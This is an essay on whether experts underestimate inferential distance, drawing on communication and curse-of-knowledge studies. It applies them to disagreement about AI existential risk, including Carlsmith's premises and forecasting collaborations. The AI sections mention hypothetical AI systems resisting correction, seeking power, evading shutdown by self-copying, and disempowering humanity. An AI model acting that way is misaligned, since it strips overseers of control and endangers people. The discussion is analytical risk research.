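Defenders of the reading norm, its critics and people who want a shorter path all assume that experts misjudge what others understand. The assumption combines two claims: that speakers think a message got through when it didn't, and that they underestimate how much a listener has to learn before it can make sense. Suppose a researcher tells a newcomer that a machine would resist correction. She may wrongly think he knows what she means by "resist". Or she may know that he lacks background but think one sentence will supply it when he needs four or five steps. Psychologists have often tested whether people misjudge how well a single message was understood. They have done much less on chains of prerequisites, the main subject of *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*.

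### Whether a message got through

The most famous experiment comes from unpublished work by Elizabeth Newton in 1990. Some participants picked from a list of 25 familiar songs and tapped out the rhythm, and others tried to name the song from the taps alone. According to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, listeners named three of 120 tapped songs, or 2.5 percent. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, had expected far more, about half in the usual retelling.

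Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested ordinary speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), an experiment that Yudkowsky cites in his essay on the illusion of transparency on LessWrong. Forty speakers each read sixteen ambiguous sentences to a listener and tried to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either person could have the gun. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. Even so, 80 percent of them overestimated how often they were understood, according to Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*

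In *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report, Schonwlad writes that listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the time. According to the report, when speakers thought a listener had understood, they were wrong 46 percent of the time, and they made the opposite mistake in only 12 percent of cases. These figures can't all be right as stated. Out of 100 sentences, listeners understood 61. If speakers wrongly doubted 12 percent of those, they correctly thought they had been understood on about 54. For speakers to be wrong 46 percent of the time when they thought they had been understood, listeners would have had to misunderstand at least 46 sentences, but they misunderstood only 39.

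The figures are consistent if 46 percent is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought were understood, or about 18 of the 39. Speakers would then have felt understood on 72 sentences out of 100 but were actually understood on 61, and they would have been wrong a quarter of the times they felt understood, not half. The news report seems to have reversed a conditional probability, the same mistake Yudkowsky's follower made about yellow bananas in 2002.

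Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning but hadn't spoken the sentences. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate the listeners' understanding, so knowing what a sentence means is not enough to produce the error. Schonwlad reports Keysar's view that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are. If Keysar is right, a colleague who already knows the argument may judge an explanation better than the person who wrote it.

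*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar effect in email. Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that people writing a sarcastic message "hear" the sarcasm and expect the reader to hear it too. The readers also overestimated how well they had understood. Because they didn't know what the writer intended, that knowledge can't explain their mistake.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* repeated the spoken version with 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, mostly in Beijing, using a method registered in advance. Each speaker said twelve phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings with each. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The 120 Americans mentioned earlier then listened to the recordings and could read the phrases and their possible meanings in English.

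| Listeners | Correct answers | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans without Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

When the two people shared a language, both thought the exchange had succeeded 61 percent of the time, and they were both wrong in about half of those cases. So in nearly three exchanges out of ten, the exchange failed and neither person had a reason to ask a question.

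In this experiment they couldn't have asked anyway, because the method didn't allow replies. The researchers think their results apply directly to notes, lectures and other one-way communication, and only tentatively to conversation. That makes the results more worrying for someone who answers critics with a link to an essay than for someone who briefs a politician in person and can check that they've been understood. But conversation doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. The same paper describes a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of patients, the incoming intern failed to recognise what the departing intern considered the most important information, yet the interns rated the handover highly.

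Replies can also be ambiguous. In the paper's example, a man called Y. Bassok gave a travel agent his first initial. The agent heard "why" and answered, "Because we need it for the reservation." He explained, then spelled out his surname, but she took the final "O.K." to mean "okay" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

Understanding part of a message may make people overestimate their understanding even more. Ren and colleagues played Spanish or a Chinese dialect to 116 Italians and 296 native Mandarin speakers who knew neither. Each group overestimated its understanding more when the language was close to its own. The Italians identified the intended meaning of the Spanish phrases 40 percent of the time, better than chance, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy justified. All participants saw written translations, so the familiar sounds raised their confidence but added little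 information about what the words meant.

Arguments about AI risk may have the same problem, since their vocabulary also sounds familiar. But no one has run this experiment with technical arguments, and identifying a tone of voice is very different from following a line of reasoning. Keysar co-wrote all three papers on spoken phrases, so replications by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

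### How knowing the answer distorts a forecast

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty informed people have in predicting what uninformed people think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested for it with money at stake in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Later groups saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to estimate the average prediction of the 51. Economic theory usually assumes that people can do this, because they only need to ignore the actual earnings.

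The researchers measured how far people failed to ignore it with a quantity they called *w*:

estimate = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × average uninformed prediction

Someone who completely ignores the extra information has a *w* of 0, and someone who assumes that everybody shares it has a *w* of 1. If the uninformed students predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, someone who estimates that the students predicted $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

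Informed people showed some of this bias even when they earned a dollar for each close estimate. Telling them the right answer after each company made no detectable difference, although only 13 people received this feedback. Trading reduced the bias to about half that of people working alone. Two groups of nine students did this, using assets whose value depended on what the 51 had predicted. Another 31 students, who never saw the actual earnings, guessed the average prediction without systematic error.

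The example of Diamond Shamrock, one company in the study, suggests how the bias works. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller the following year. Camerer and colleagues point out that this sentence stands out only because it explains the 1980 result, yet someone who knows that result may think any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back. Likewise, someone who has accepted an argument for years may see its premises as obviously relevant, while a newcomer sees them as a few remarks among many.

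People don't seem to expect that knowing more can make them worse at predicting how uninformed people will perform. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants valued extra information for making such predictions, even when having it reduced their earnings. Tullis and Feder (2023) cite research in which telling people to avoid the curse of knowledge failed to reduce it. If that also holds for explanations, a speaker who has read about inferential distance may still underestimate it.

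Some versions of the effect are much smaller than they first appeared. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told about 150 adults a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister then moves it. Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container gave a 34 percent chance that Vicki would look there first. Participants who knew only that it had been moved gave 23 percent. Vicki knew nothing about the move, so knowing where the violin went should not have changed their answers.

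Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran this test seven more times, with more than 3,000 people. The difference between informed and uninformed participants was clearly significant in only two of the seven experiments. Overall, the difference was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. If the answers followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen informed person would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 56 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that an effect of this size would have relatively little influence on how people judge others' perspectives in real life. But their story makes Vicki's ignorance obvious, unlike that of many audiences.

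Speakers also adjust to their listeners. In Keysar and Henly's experiment, they were less likely to overestimate their success when the ambiguity lay in a single word, such as "letter", which intonation can't resolve. The Mandarin speakers lowered their estimate from 70 to 50 percent for listeners who knew no Chinese. This was a larger drop than the 9-point fall in actual success, but their first estimate was so high that the lower one was still 15 points too optimistic. These experiments show partial adjustment, so they don't support the idea that people treat everyone else as knowing exactly what they know.

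### From one message to a chain of prerequisites

None of the experiments so far had participants estimate how many things a listener would have to learn. A tapper who expects the listener to recognise "Happy Birthday" misjudges a single message, and the listener has known the song since childhood. Yudkowsky's claim is about listeners who lack the background knowledge they need to understand an explanation.

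A speaker who overestimates how many people know each prerequisite of an argument can overestimate by much more how many know all of them. Suppose an argument has seven prerequisites, and the speaker thinks 95 percent of the audience knows each one when only 80 percent does. If knowing one is independent of knowing another, the speaker should expect 70 percent of the audience to know all seven, but only 21 percent will. An error of 15 points at each step has become an error of 49 points. If the true figure for each step is 90 percent and the speaker guesses 92, the totals are 48 and 56 percent, a difference of only 8 points. The error over the whole chain therefore depends heavily on the error at each step, and the studies of stories, songs and company earnings don't give a figure for that.

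Education research addresses this question more directly. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder reported four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. People's own knowledge influenced their estimates. Tullis and Feder also discuss evidence that teachers systematically overestimate what their students know. They distinguish calibration, or getting the overall level right, from resolution, or telling which questions novices will find harder. An explainer needs both, because someone who knows that an audience will struggle but not where may spend ten minutes on a step that everyone already accepts.

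Trivia questions don't depend on one another, however, whereas the steps in learning a skill often do. In a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds, people predicted how long a beginner would need to learn basic mobile phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, says the study found that experts are "cursed" when they make such predictions. Accounts of the study disagree on whether experts guessed too long or too short a time, but the usual one is too short, as Yudkowsky would expect. Even so, this wouldn't show that experts underestimate the number of steps, because beginners may just take longer over each one.

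Experts can also be wrong about what they are able to explain. *The Curse of Expertise* found that people with more expertise were more confident about explaining topics in their field, but were surprised by how limited their understanding was once they wrote out a full explanation. Better-educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but were overconfident on topics related to their own university subject. This supports the advice to write down every step, since writing may expose gaps that a speaker doesn't notice in conversation. It also lends some support to the earlier commenter's view that people who can't explain something usually don't understand it.

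Education researchers use the term "expert blind spot" for teachers' mistakes about the order of prerequisites. People who know a subject well tend to plan lessons around its formal structure, which may not match the order in which beginners find things easy. For instance, mathematics teachers may assume that students need equations before they can solve word problems, although students can often solve simple ones by common sense. Because these teachers add an unnecessary prerequisite, their mistake shows that experts can also overestimate how much an explanation must cover, the opposite of what Yudkowsky claims. A writer who asks critics of AI risk to study quantum mechanics first could be making the same mistake.

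Research on prior knowledge finds that students who know more at the start of a course usually know more at the end. This gives the defenders of required reading some support, but those students may only have kept their initial lead. To show that a prerequisite matters, a researcher would have to teach it to some students and not others, then compare how much each group learned from the same later lesson. Nobody appears to have done this with the Sequences and an argument about AI.

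### The evolutionary explanation and its rival

Yudkowsky attributed the error to life in small hunter-gatherer bands, where he thought everyone had the same background knowledge. Anthropological evidence supports parts of this account and contradicts others.

Bands are rarely closed. People marry into other bands, move between them, trade and meet at seasonal gatherings, so over a lifetime a person can come to know many people outside the group. A limit of 200 on someone's social world is therefore too low, but this weakens the argument only a little. Neighbouring bands generally hunt the same animals and live in much the same way, so a visitor from one of them would already know what an oasis is.

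Specialist and secret knowledge is a bigger difficulty. In many Aboriginal Australian societies, senior men and women keep certain religious knowledge to themselves and reveal it to initiates in stages, over years. Many hunter-gatherer societies also have healers who know things that others don't. People there can hear a claim they can't check and accept that the speaker knows more than they do. They don't necessarily conclude that someone who offers no obvious support is a liar or an idiot. But an elder guarding a secret isn't trying to explain it to outsiders, so the practice wouldn't give anyone much experience of explaining something across a large inferential gap.

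The way hunter-gatherers teach fits the story somewhat better. Their children learn a great deal by watching adults, joining in and practising with other children. Adults also demonstrate and correct, but long verbal explanations of abstract ideas seem to play a small part. Yet skills such as tracking take years to master, and adults who have learned them know this. So even if people evolved to expect short inferential distances, they could evidently learn to expect long ones. Present-day hunter-gatherers are also not copies of people who lived tens of thousands of years ago, so evidence about them can make the story more or less plausible but can't confirm it.

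In 2010 a LessWrong member proposed the simpler explanation that people may underestimate how much they have to explain because they underestimate how long most tasks take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The member also suggested that the error might depend on experience. Someone who has always lived among like-minded people would expect short inferential distances, while someone who has often argued with people of radically different beliefs might expect them to be longer than they are.

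These explanations lead to different predictions. If people make the error because they assume a shared background, it should mostly disappear once they know the background is missing. The Mandarin speakers knew the Americans didn't know Chinese, yet their overestimate only shrank from 26 points to 15. The planning fallacy mainly affects people's forecasts about their own projects, and outsiders tend to be less optimistic. The results for Keysar and Henly's overhearers fit this pattern, since they knew as much as the speakers did but showed no systematic bias in judging the listeners' understanding.

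But people sometimes underestimate how quickly they will learn. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports six experiments in which people who had just tried a new product expected to master it more slowly than they did. They didn't anticipate how soon the task would become automatic. This doesn't refute the explanation proposed in 2010, because an expert who stopped struggling years ago could well make the opposite mistake, but it does mean the explanation has to be about people who already know the material.

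Tullis and Feder also note that the curse of knowledge occurs in several cultures, as one would expect if it were part of human nature. But any tendency to start from one's own view and adjust too little would produce the same pattern, whatever its origin. The evidence is easier to explain by that tendency and some ordinary optimism than by an account of life in prehistoric bands. Under either explanation, the advice for someone explaining AI risk is to find out what the audience knows.

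### Attempts to measure inferential distance

There doesn't seem to be an established way to measure inferential distance between real people. The 2010 discussion on LessWrong included one proposal. A listener infers the thought behind a speaker's words partly from how likely they think someone with that thought would be to choose those words. The distance would be large when the speaker considers the words a much more natural expression of the thought than the listener does. Researchers could have one person explain a simple problem to another, test the second person's comprehension, and use text-compression software to estimate how much information the explanation contained.

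Another member objected that this would measure the wrong thing. He said that when he had trouble accepting a conclusion, he had usually understood the words but found the idea implausible because he lacked some background knowledge or habit of thought. He would have passed a comprehension test. As measures of inferential distance, the experiments on songs, sarcasm and ambiguous sentences have the same limitation, because they test whether listeners identified the meaning, not whether they could see why it might be true.

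*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) gives a more exact definition of distance in a mathematical model. A learner starts with some concepts and has rules about which concepts make others accessible. The distance to a new concept is the smallest number of steps those rules allow. One learner might go from counting to addition, then to arrays (objects set out in rows and columns) and finally to multiplication. Another might go from counting to arrays, then to addition and multiplication. Both start three steps from multiplication, but a lesson on arrays straight after counting helps only the second learner and is unintelligible to the first.

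The model has a sharp threshold. If a target is three steps away, two lessons give no chance of reaching it, and three are enough if they come in the right order. A teacher with six lessons could therefore teach multiplication to two such learners by giving them three lessons each, but would teach it to nobody by dividing the lessons equally among three learners.

The model also shows how teaching everyone the same course can slow learning. A single course for both learners could cover addition, arrays, addition again and then multiplication, which takes four lessons when each learner needs only three. With more kinds of learner, a common course can be slower than individual teaching by a factor proportional to the number of kinds. This supports adapting explanations to the listener over sending everyone the same essays. But the model counts only the learner's time, and a forum would soon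 run out of volunteers if its members had to write a separate course for each newcomer.

Taşkesen proves these results from the model's assumptions and doesn't test them on people. The model has no fixed unit of distance, because the person using it decides what counts as one concept. So testing whether people underestimate the number of steps requires an agreed list of steps.

*KnowSim* (2026), a method for testing how well AI assistants fit their explanations to a user, includes a way to draw up such a list. It arranges a subject as a graph of ideas and scores how much more abstract each idea is than the one before it. A gap below 0.15 counts as easy and one above 0.3 as difficult, and the instructions are to add an intermediate idea if a gap would exceed about 0.35. These thresholds are design choices, and the learners are simulated, so the scores don't show how hard a person would find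 any step.

*KnowSim*'s rule for prerequisites could still be applied to people. Under this rule, one idea is a prerequisite for another only if misunderstanding the first would make a learner misinterpret the second, rather than just miss some nuance. Step 2 of the earlier AI argument is a prerequisite for step 6, because someone who thinks a goal must be a conscious wish will misread step 6. The many-worlds interpretation isn't a prerequisite, since never having heard of it won't make anyone misinterpret any of the seven steps. Researchers could ask people who write about AI risk to predict which steps newcomers would get wrong, then ask newcomers to explain each step in their own words.

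## Whether missing background explains disagreement about AI risk

If speakers leave out steps their listeners need, some people who reject the case for AI risk may never have heard it properly explained. More background would then bring their views closer to those of people who worry about AI. Others may have followed every step and rejected one, and explaining the steps again won't help.

### What a gap in an argument tells a listener

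One LessWrong reader, after rereading Yudkowsky's posts on failed explanation, concluded that inferential distance should make listeners as well as speakers more careful. The reader thought that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even to be ridiculous, inferential distance is a much more likely cause than a real flaw.

A commenter on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* defended refusing any claim with missing steps, as a protection against humbug, but noted that people don't always refuse such claims. Scientists have made headway with the public, but so has humbug, and societies have always had a place for people who claim esoteric knowledge. So winning over an audience that lacks the background isn't good evidence that a speaker is right.

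Both pieces of advice can be good, depending on who is speaking. Suppose a listener without background notices an apparent gap in 80 percent of sound arguments and 95 percent of unsound ones. Noticing a gap is then very weak evidence that an argument is unsound. If she had given the argument a 30 percent chance of being sound, she should lower it to about 27 percent, and if she had given it 95 percent, to about 94. A specialist who sees gaps in only 10 percent of sound arguments, but in the same 95 percent of unsound ones, should drop from 30 percent to about 4.

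The reader's advice therefore works well for a physics lecture, where the listener has good reason to start near 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't provide a starting point for AI risk. A large inferential distance makes the feeling that something is missing less informative, but it isn't evidence for the argument. Someone who attributes every gap to their own ignorance will end up agreeing with whichever expert they hear.

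Another commenter on the 2007 post thought that whether to believe an authority depends entirely on how much reason one has to trust it. It would be rational to believe someone who had never been wrong, perhaps even over one's own senses. Nobody has a record like that on human extinction, and the specialists disagree. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 percent.

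Expert averages don't settle the matter either, because a newcomer must first decide which experts to defer to, and that takes some of the background the newcomer lacks. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25 percent for a similar outcome before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that the group was heavily selected for shared beliefs, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

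### How confidence falls along a chain

A listener who can't check every step of an argument can still count the steps. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. At 90 percent a step, it is about 35 percent. The steps must average a little over 93 percent for the chance that all ten are true to exceed half.

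A long argument can be reliable if each step is almost certain. This is why mathematicians trust proofs with hundreds of steps, and ten steps at 99 percent each have about a 90 percent chance of all being true. Multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure if the steps tend to be true or false together, unless each probability already assumes that the earlier steps are true. In the extreme case, where ten steps at 90 percent each are either all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is 90 percent.

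In 2010 a LessWrong commenter asked Yudkowsky whether each step in his reasoning was so close to certain that all of them combined were nearly certain too. The commenter suggested he might reply that his case was a web of arguments that could survive the failure of some of them. If so, the commenter said, lay readers would benefit from references to the relevant parts of his writings, instead of being told to read the whole thing before criticising it.

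A web of arguments does help, but less than the number of arguments suggests. If three fully independent arguments for the same conclusion each have ten steps, and each step has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one argument succeeds is about 72 percent, compared with 35 percent for a single argument. If all three share the same five steps, the chance is 55 percent, and adding more arguments that share those steps could never raise it above 59 percent. Different accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe usually share steps, such as the claim that AI systems will become far more capable than people.

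Yudkowsky instead replied that the positive arguments were simple, and that the long ones mostly refuted fallacies and answered objections. For instance, he said the case for expecting an unfriendly AI was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly and most intuitive ways of building a friendly one fail. He called such claims "antipredictions" because they sound bold only to people who wrongly focus their expectations on humanlike machines. Someone answered that they were antipredictions only compared with science-fiction robots, and that most possible artificial minds would be neither friendly nor unfriendly.

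That objection has some force, especially since developers don't choose a mind at random from all the possible ones. But Yudkowsky's reply helps distinguish the number of steps a newcomer needs from the number of uncertain premises. Step 2 of the earlier seven-step example, that "goal" doesn't mean a conscious wish, may take a long time to explain, but someone who understands it has little left to doubt. Step 4, that designers can't yet give a system exactly the goal they intend, is a claim about the world that could be false. A sceptic who lowers their confidence by 10 percent for every step, including those that only clear up a misunderstanding, will be too sceptical.

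Splitting a claim into stages can also lower an estimate without new evidence. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, for a total of about 2 percent, and Trump won. Yudkowsky later called this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and they are reluctant to put any stage close to 100 percent. They also overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage.

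The effect can be large. Someone who thinks a claim is 80 percent likely, then divides it into ten parts and modestly gives each one 90 percent, will end up at 35 percent for the whole claim. To stay at 80 percent, she would have to give each part almost 98 percent on average.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out what he called "premises in a complete argument for catastrophe" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021). He assigned a probability to each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true. His estimates cover the period up to 2070.

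| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
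| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. That increase doesn't require a dramatic shift on any one premise, since raising just the two 40 percent figures to 57 percent would double the overall estimate.

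*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different list of claims. One of its preconditions is that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use. If a reader added this to Carlsmith's list as a seventh premise at 80 percent, the overall probability would fall from 5.1 to 4.1 percent, even though his first premise already covers a system's understanding of its situation. The number of steps depends partly on who writes the list, so it gives a sceptic little reason to reject the argument.

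The table makes it easier to tell disagreement from confusion. A critic might put the third premise at 5 percent because she expects safe designs to be about as easy for developers to build as dangerous ones, which would bring her total to about 0.6 percent. A defender who wants to blame missing background would have to say what she has misunderstood about that premise. She could also reject some popular ideas about AI without rejecting this argument, since Carlsmith puts less weight than some writers on an extremely rapid increase in capabilities, AI systems that improve themselves, and a single actor coming to dominate the world.

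### Eighty hours of argument

A forecasting tournament in 2022 led to an unusually direct test of whether missing background explained the disagreement. AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them.

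The organisers of an adversarial collaboration on AI risk took seriously the possibility that missing background explains the disagreement. In April and May 2023 they recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The results appeared in 2024, with a summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A journal article, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis*.

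The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

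| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Another sceptic changed an answer only to correct a typo. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, so the discussion may not have caused even the small convergence in the table.

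The eighty hours spent on the Forecasting Research Institute's project is twice the time it takes to read the 2015 edition of the Sequences, and five times the reading that a LessWrong moderator prescribed in 2023. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics could explain that alignment is technically difficult, that companies have incentives to be careless and that systems with different goals may compete for the same resources. The concerned participants explained the sceptics' arguments equally well. The Institute treats this as moderate evidence that neither misunderstanding nor a lack of engagement explains the dispute.

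People can list arguments without fully understanding them, as Yudkowsky learned from a follower in 2002, and the researchers allow for a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Their sample was also small, and they chose people who disagreed strongly, who are probably harder to persuade than most. All the sceptics had already spent months on the 2022 tournament. If that had filled the gaps in their background, the later study could not show how the same arguments affect newcomers. Open Philanthropy funded the project and referred many of the concerned participants, though the result does not make that side look persuasive.

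The groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone. People can understand every concept in the debate and still disagree about how soon AI will displace humans and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone.

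Several sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A concerned participant replied that avoiding extinction would also require many things to go right. If survival depends on five conditions, each 80 percent likely, its chance is only 33 percent. Multiplying probabilities doesn't show which outcome to treat as the default, and the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

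Participants proposed about 250 questions that could settle the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and wanted real demonstrations. This difference is a form of inferential distance under the oldest definition in LessWrong's glossary, which included standards for what counts as a good reason. But calling it missing background is misleading, because the sceptics had their own standard and many had earned their reputations by using it.

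Superforecasters' record mostly concerns the near future. In one forecasting competition they entered, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They can also be wrong about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The specialists were closer, but both groups predicted too late a date. Their errors about mathematics don't show which group is right about extinction.

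### What AI experts have read

Other evidence comes from comparing what people know with what they believe. Besides testing short readings, Field asked his 111 experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
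|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37 percent knew something about it. Even so, most of these machine learning experts had at best heard of the concept, which is step 5 of the earlier example.

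Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Experts familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

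The relationship is weak, however. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The groups are also small. If 23 percent of 111 people knew scalable oversight, that group had about 26 people, and 15 percent of it is about four people.

Some of those 26 were probably AI safety researchers, who need the terms for their work. Field's averages for these researchers on his nine statements are all consistent with only seven people answering. Their average on the statement about turning AI off was so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then 21 percent of the other 19 agreed, which is closer to the 41 percent among people who didn't know the idea.

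Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reading changed anyone's mind, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about alignment. Field avoided this problem by assigning readings at random and found no detectable effect, although a passage that takes a few minutes to read can't supply much background.

Experts could also worry about AI risk without knowing the vocabulary. Seventy-seven percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, so a researcher can evidently hold something close to the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

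Each group lacked some of the other's background. The safety researchers knew less than the others about machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, which represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. An engineer could use much the same evidence that Field has for his suggestion to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know how it works.

Some of the experts' written objections had little to do with missing concepts. One expert complained that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and said the same reasoning about computer chips would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, far below the size of an atom. Another accepted that intelligence and autonomy are separate things, but argued that present language models have no goals of their own. More explanation of the orthogonality thesis wouldn't answer either objection.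 Answering them would require evidence that the trend will continue and a reason to expect future systems to act more independently.

Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the estimates of risk their Harvard audience gave before the event. This doesn't fit well with the idea that background produces concern, but Field's experts and the Harvard audience were very different groups. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so people who knew the arguments well and found them silly may have stayed at home. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only afterwards, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that these people may have been better placed to appreciate a counterargument from the discussion, that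 language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. If so, background sometimes helps people see why an argument for danger might fail.

The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders raised a similar question about whether reading had influenced people's answers. A commenter complained that the organisers had recommended memos promoting concern about one danger, that a group of people might use AI to seize power. An organiser agreed that some attendees had read the memos before answering the survey, but doubted that the memos had influenced them as strongly as the commenter suggested. The organisers could not check this because they had no answers from before the attendees read the memos.

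### What LessWrong members have read

If the Sequences supply the missing background, LessWrong is the obvious place to look for their effects. Among the 1,090 respondents to its 2011 survey, 8 percent had never looked at the Sequences and about 21 percent had only glanced at them. About 54 percent had read at least half, including 23 percent who had read almost all. Even some of the earliest readers hadn't finished, since 302 respondents had been around since Yudkowsky was still writing the essays, but only 253 in total had read nearly all of them.

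Members also disagreed about which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out most of humanity. In the 2011 survey, about one in six chose unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. Each person could name only one danger, so the others may still have thought AI was dangerous. But many people had evidently read a large part of the Sequences without putting AI first. Estimating the effect of reading would require comparing the answers of people who had read different amounts, and even then the people who read most might have been the most worried to begin with.

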